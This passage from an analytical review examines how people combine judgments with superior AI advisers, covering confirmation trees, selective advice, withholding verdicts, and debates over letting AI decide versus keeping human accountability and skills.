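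Participants gave the advice more weight when the adviser's view was better than their own. The data favoured the explanation that people considered both views over one in which they considered only one, by a factor of at least 6 for every shape and both kinds of adviser. Participants still favoured their own estimates overall, though less so when they thought the adviser was an AI.

All the participants saw the adviser's angle, so the experiment shows that people use such information but not how much accuracy they gain from it. The angles were also easy to compare. In a separate experiment, 200 people could usually tell which of two views would give the better estimate. A doctor would find it much harder to judge whether a program's training data were more informative than the doctor's own experience.

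This remedy should still work with an adviser that is better on every trait, but for a different reason. People should follow such an adviser by default, so they gain most from knowing what information it lacked. If a program listed the records it had used, a doctor might notice that last week's blood test was missing. That would be a specific reason to reconsider the recommendation, and a much safer one than a feeling that this patient is an exception.

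### Evidence without a verdict

An AI can also show what it has found without giving its conclusion. A fact-checking program might display the relevant passages but not label the claim true or false. People then can't copy a wrong verdict and have to examine the evidence themselves. This is meant to reduce over-reliance. Shi and colleagues cite work including Jain and colleagues' (2026) study of fact-checking for the point that explanations can make people more willing to accept a recommendation even when it is wrong.

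The drawback is that the verdict may be the most useful thing a better adviser offers. In Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews, mentioned earlier, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. Some participants saw only an explanation, such as a heatmap of the words that most influenced the AI's verdict, while others also saw the verdict itself. The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues implies that adding the verdict raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points, whether people saw heatmaps or example reviews. Even with a random heatmap, people who saw the verdict were about 12 points more accurate than those who saw a real heatmap and no verdict.

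These participants could barely tell fake reviews from real ones, so the highlighted words probably meant little to them. People who understand the evidence can make better use of it. The law students in the court experiment benefited from quotations they could check, although they also saw the assistant's verdict. Withholding the verdict therefore makes most sense when the person is about as good as the AI at judging the evidence. When the AI is much better, withholding its verdict probably does more harm than good, unless someone combines the person's answer with the AI's afterwards.

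### Selective and skill-matched advice

An adviser doesn't have to comment on every case. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, point out that advice can improve a decision only when it contradicts the person, and that experts spend a lot of time on such contradictions. They designed an adviser that learns about one particular expert and withholds advice that it expects to do more harm than good. It needs to estimate how likely the expert is to accept the advice, how likely the advice and the expert's own answer are to be right, and how much a better decision is worth compared with the expert's time. In simplified form:

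value of advice = chance of acceptance × (chance the advice is right − chance the person is right) − cost of reconsidering

Suppose an AI disagrees with someone on a yes-or-no question and is 73% likely to be right, and the person accepts 34% of such advice. Giving the advice adds 0.34 × (0.73 − 0.27), or about 0.16 correct answers per case. If having to reconsider is as bad for the person as losing 0.05 correct answers, the advice is worth giving. If the AI were only 55% likely to be right, its advice would add about 0.03 correct answers, which is less than 0.05, so the AI should stay silent.

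Wolczynski and colleagues tested their adviser on real data with simulated decision makers. It added more value than conventional advisers and avoided leading to worse decisions than the decision makers would have made alone. Real people might respond differently, for instance by taking the AI's silence as agreement.

In this framework, a less accurate adviser can be the better one if it does well on the cases the expert tends to get wrong. That advantage disappears when the adviser is better than the expert on every type of case. The main reason to withhold advice is then that considering it takes the expert's time, which may still be reason enough on minor decisions.

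A person may also be unable to carry out the advice, and skill-matched advice addresses this problem. In chess, a program's strongest move may depend on the player finding several difficult moves afterwards. Suppose this move wins 90% of games with the right follow-up and 30% without it, and the player finds the follow-up half the time. The player will win 60% of games. Now suppose a simpler move wins 75% with the right follow-up and 30% without it, but the player finds the follow-up 90% of the time. The player will win about 70%. An adviser built for this player should recommend the simpler move, even though a strong program playing alone should choose the other one.

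An adviser can therefore be better on all three traits and still give advice that doesn't help. A treatment plan, similarly, could be too complicated for the patient to follow. But skill-matching doesn't help with a single judgment, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, because there is nothing to carry out afterwards. Simplifying the answer would only make it less accurate.

### Learning from good advice

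Advice on one case can also improve a person's first opinion on the next. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) argue that researchers have overlooked this benefit because they usually compare first and final answers to the same question.

The proposed mechanism is that someone whose estimates are regularly 30% higher than the adviser's can start to lower them before seeing any advice. In the first of three experiments, participants estimated the distances between European capitals. After 10 estimates without advice, they made another 20 with the same adviser throughout, a different adviser each time or no adviser. The group with no adviser showed how much people improve through practice alone. The advice came from people in an earlier test and was off by 43% on average, while participants' own practice estimates were off by 64%.

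Across the three experiments, Schultze and colleagues found that advice improved people's later first estimates, particularly when the advice was good. People didn't need to be told how accurate the adviser was. Some of this improvement may come from learning which answers are plausible, since the advisers' advantage in the first experiment came mostly from avoiding wild guesses. The worst participant was off by 458% on average, and the worst adviser by 146%.

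This remedy should work especially well with a superior adviser, and the benefit remains when the adviser is unavailable. However, people can learn to correct a consistent tendency to guess too high or too low, but not random errors. They may also pick up the adviser's own tendencies and so share more of its mistakes. A person can then become much more accurate alone while having less to add to the adviser's answer.

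### The hybrid confirmation tree

All these remedies still require someone to weigh the advice. The hybrid confirmation tree avoids this by never showing anyone the AI's answer before they judge the case. Andersen, Analytis and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation trees*, proposed the idea as a way to use AI that matches or outperforms experts while a human expert still approves every decision. For a yes-or-no question, it works as follows:

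1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the same case.
3. If they agree, their answer is final.
4. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer is final.

Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on the ten datasets described earlier. They combined the AI's answers with those of every possible pair of people who had judged the same case without help, rather than testing the tree with new participants. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, although in four of them the data are also compatible with no difference. Across all the data, the advantage was 4.45 points.

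The tree does better because a second person accepts correct AI answers more often than someone who has already disagreed with the AI.

| When the first person and the AI disagree | Ordinary advice | Confirmation tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right: final answer agrees with it | 34% | 71% |
| AI is wrong: final answer rejects it | 80% | 47% |

The tree is worse at catching the AI's mistakes, but it gains more than it loses, because the AI was right and the first person wrong in 21% of all cases, while the reverse was true in only 13%. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, the weakest third gained most from the tree, doing 8 points better with it than with ordinary advice, compared with 2 points for the strongest third. The weakest third's advantage rose to 17 points when the second person was a strong performer, so it makes sense to save experts for the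 disagreements.

The main drawback is that the tree requires a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. On average, the tree takes about a third more human judgments than ordinary advice. This makes the comparison slightly unfair, because a second opinion might improve ordinary advice too. In real use, the second person would also know that the case had caused a disagreement, which might affect their judgment.

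*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) also compared the tree with a vote among three people. On six datasets, the tree was up to 10 points more accurate and reduced the cost of decisions by 28% to 44%.

### How the tree compares with the AI alone

On a yes-or-no question, the tree always gives the answer that a majority of the two people and the AI would give. If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, then

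accuracy of the tree = h² + 2·a·h·(1 − h)

The first term covers cases where both people are right, and the second covers cases where one of them is right and so is the AI. The tree overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it. It therefore beats the AI alone only if two people who agree with each other are more likely to be right than the AI is:

h² / (1 − h)² > a / (1 − a)

| Accuracy of each person | Tree, AI right 80% | Tree, AI right 95% | Tree, AI right 99% | AI alone does better above |
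|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74.4% | 81.6% | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.4% | 95.7% | 94.1% |
| 90% | 95.4% | 98.1% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The tree works well for skilled people whose AI is only moderately better than they are. If people are right 60% of the time, the tree would be right only 84% of the time even with a perfect AI, because both people would be wrong in the other 16% of cases and outvote it. The tree also does worse than a better AI alone when people and the AI make nearly the same mistakes, as Berger and colleagues show.

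Across the ten datasets, the second person's answers gained about 6 points by rejecting the AI's mistakes (47% of 13) and lost about 6 by rejecting its correct answers (29% of 21). On these averages, the tree recovers what ordinary advice loses but does no better than the AI alone.

On the fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so the formula predicts that the tree will be right about 70% of the time. Participants who saw the AI's verdict and were told its accuracy were right 6 percentage points more often than the tree. When an adviser is this far ahead, it is better to show people its answer and tell them how reliable it is than to outvote it.

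### The argument for letting the adviser decide

If neither advice nor the tree does better than a superior AI alone, there is an obvious case for letting the AI decide:

1. The adviser is more accurate than the person at this task.
2. When people have the last word, they reject more of the adviser's correct answers than of its mistakes.
3. Their last word therefore makes decisions less accurate.
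4. For this task, accuracy matters more than anything else that would be lost.
5. So the adviser should decide.

Amin and colleagues come closest to this conclusion when they predict that AI will eventually do better alone unless people learn to use it better. The philosophical accounts of authority discussed earlier offer another reason. If Raz is right, someone who defers to a superior adviser is not giving up their own goals.

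The first premise is true by definition for an adviser that is better on every trait. The second is true on average but not in every case. People did worse than the AI in the meta-analyses and the house-price experiment, but roughly matched it in the court experiment and in Introzzi's dot experiments, so the loss is avoidable in some conditions. Even then, a weaker version of the argument holds, because a person who only matches the AI adds time and expense without adding accuracy.

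People do catch some of the AI's mistakes, so identifying those cases would improve accuracy. On the safety tasks studied by Shi and colleagues, Anthropic's Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, and someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the people would have been right 78.0% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried to choose between the two answers automatically, using signals such as each side's confidence, in 260 combinations of datasets, signals and settings. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average accuracy was 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

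People have correct answers to contribute, but nobody has a dependable way to tell which ones they are. This strongly supports the second premise, because the AI in these tasks was only slightly better than people, which left them plenty of room to help. There is still a reason to keep asking people. Their errors had a correlation of 0.41 with the AI's, while the errors of two different AI models had a correlation of 0.60. A person was therefore a more independent check than a second AI, even if the person shouldn't always have the last word.

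### Private information and unusual cases

For accuracy, the best reason to overrule a superior adviser is a fact that it didn't have. Suppose an AI is right on 95 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and in two of its five mistakes the doctor knows something missing from the records that shows the AI is wrong. Overruling the AI only in those two cases raises the number of correct answers to 97. If the doctor also overrules it on a hunch in ten other cases, nine of which the AI had right, the number falls to 89.

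This supports a limited right to overrule, in which the person has to name a relevant fact the AI didn't have. Where possible, they could also add the fact to the AI's input and ask again. The argument for letting the AI decide is weakest in fields where people often know facts that the AI lacks and that are hard to record, such as what a nurse notices about a patient's behaviour. Researchers could measure this by having people write down their reason each time they overrule an AI, then comparing how often they were right when they cited a new fact and when they didn't.

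An AI's record comes from cases like those it was tested on, and its accuracy may drop when patients, equipment or fraudsters' behaviour changes. But people aren't necessarily better at unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues found that people working with AI did not outperform the AI even on cases unlike its training data. An unusual case should therefore justify overriding the AI only if people have a better record on that type of case. For very rare types, there may be too few cases to know who does better, and the choice then has to depend on which mistake would do more harm.

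### Disputed goals

The argument works only if everyone agrees on what a correct decision is. An AI may predict better than a judge whether someone will be arrested again, but the prediction doesn't settle how much risk justifies keeping a person in prison. Nobody can be better on every trait at answering that question, because it has no correct answer to measure accuracy, calibration or sensitivity against.

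Often, though, people can settle the goal in advance and leave individual cases to the AI. Suppose that approving an unsafe plan does ten times as much harm as rejecting a safe one. The right rule is then to reject every plan with more than a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of being unsafe. People have to choose the ten-to-one ratio, but a well-calibrated AI can estimate the chance and apply the rule more consistently than they can. Berger and colleagues make the related point about the tree that developers can set the balance between an AI's false alarms and its missed cases, whereas it is hard to train people to make one kind of error rather than the other.

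Letting the AI decide doesn't work when the goal differs from case to case. Two patients with the same scan may reasonably make different choices about surgery, because one fears the operation more than the disease. The AI can forecast the result of each option, but the patient should decide. If someone objects to the goal behind an AI's decision, making the AI more accurate doesn't address the objection.

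### Accountability

Berger and colleagues hold that people must remain involved for legal and ethical reasons, including that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held accountable. This is an objection to the fourth premise, because it means that something other than accuracy matters. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis needs someone who can explain what happened, pay compensation and change how the hospital works.

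A human signature doesn't guarantee any of this. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. The radiologist mentioned earlier, who approves every output for lack of time to check it, is in that position.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish several layers of oversight and want all of them. Some people correct single outputs as they appear. Others study the system's results over days or weeks and can redesign or retrain it, and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual rules. Even so, the distinction suggests that a hospital could hold someone responsible for a system without having that person decide each case. The manager who chose the AI, set its limits and had the authority to switch it off may be better to hold accountable than the doctor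 who clicked "approve".

### Loss of skill

People who stop making decisions may lose the ability to make them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI wears down the skills people need to supervise it. They build on what Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983, that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. The paper is about AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, and some of its evidence comes from early studies and programmers' accounts of their work. How much skill people lose in other fields is uncertain.

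People lose skills when the AI decides for them, but requiring their approval doesn't prevent this. A doctor who accepts nearly every recommendation gets little more practice than one who never sees any. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend training, rotation so that nobody supervises for too long, and systems that make people stop and think at important points, as well as the right of approval.

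The confirmation tree preserves practice better, because at least one person judges every case without help. Having people judge only a random sample without seeing the AI's answer would take less work. In a hospital with 10,000 cases a year, a 5% sample would give doctors 500 practice cases. The sample would also test the first premise of the argument. If the AI were right 95% of the time, 500 cases would be enough, once the true diagnoses were known, to measure its accuracy to within about 2 percentage points and compare it with the doctors' accuracy on the same patients.

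### What evidence would change people's minds

People who favour letting the adviser decide should reconsider if users learn to overrule it mainly when it is wrong. For a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 95% of the time, the earlier formula requires the person to reject wrong advice about 13 times as often as correct advice. In the pooled data, people rejected wrong advice only 1.2 times as often, so reaching 13 would take a very large improvement or a steady supply of facts that the AI lacks. Amin and colleagues should also be less confident in their prediction if training greatly reduces correlation neglect.

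Berger and colleagues defend human approval partly on grounds of accuracy. A field trial in which the AI alone clearly beat the confirmation tree would undermine that argument, but not their argument about accountability. To give up the accountability argument, they would need to see a working system in which someone answers for the AI's decisions and compensates the people they harm.

Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. If a hospital ran the same AI with and without case-by-case review and found no difference in harm to patients, that form of review would fail their standard, though the longer-term monitoring might still be worthwhile. Testing Mitchell and colleagues' concern that people will lose their skills would require following them for years and checking whether they can still find serious errors without help. If people who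 regularly judged a sample of cases without the AI kept their skills, the concern would be a reason to schedule such practice, but not to give people the last word on every case.
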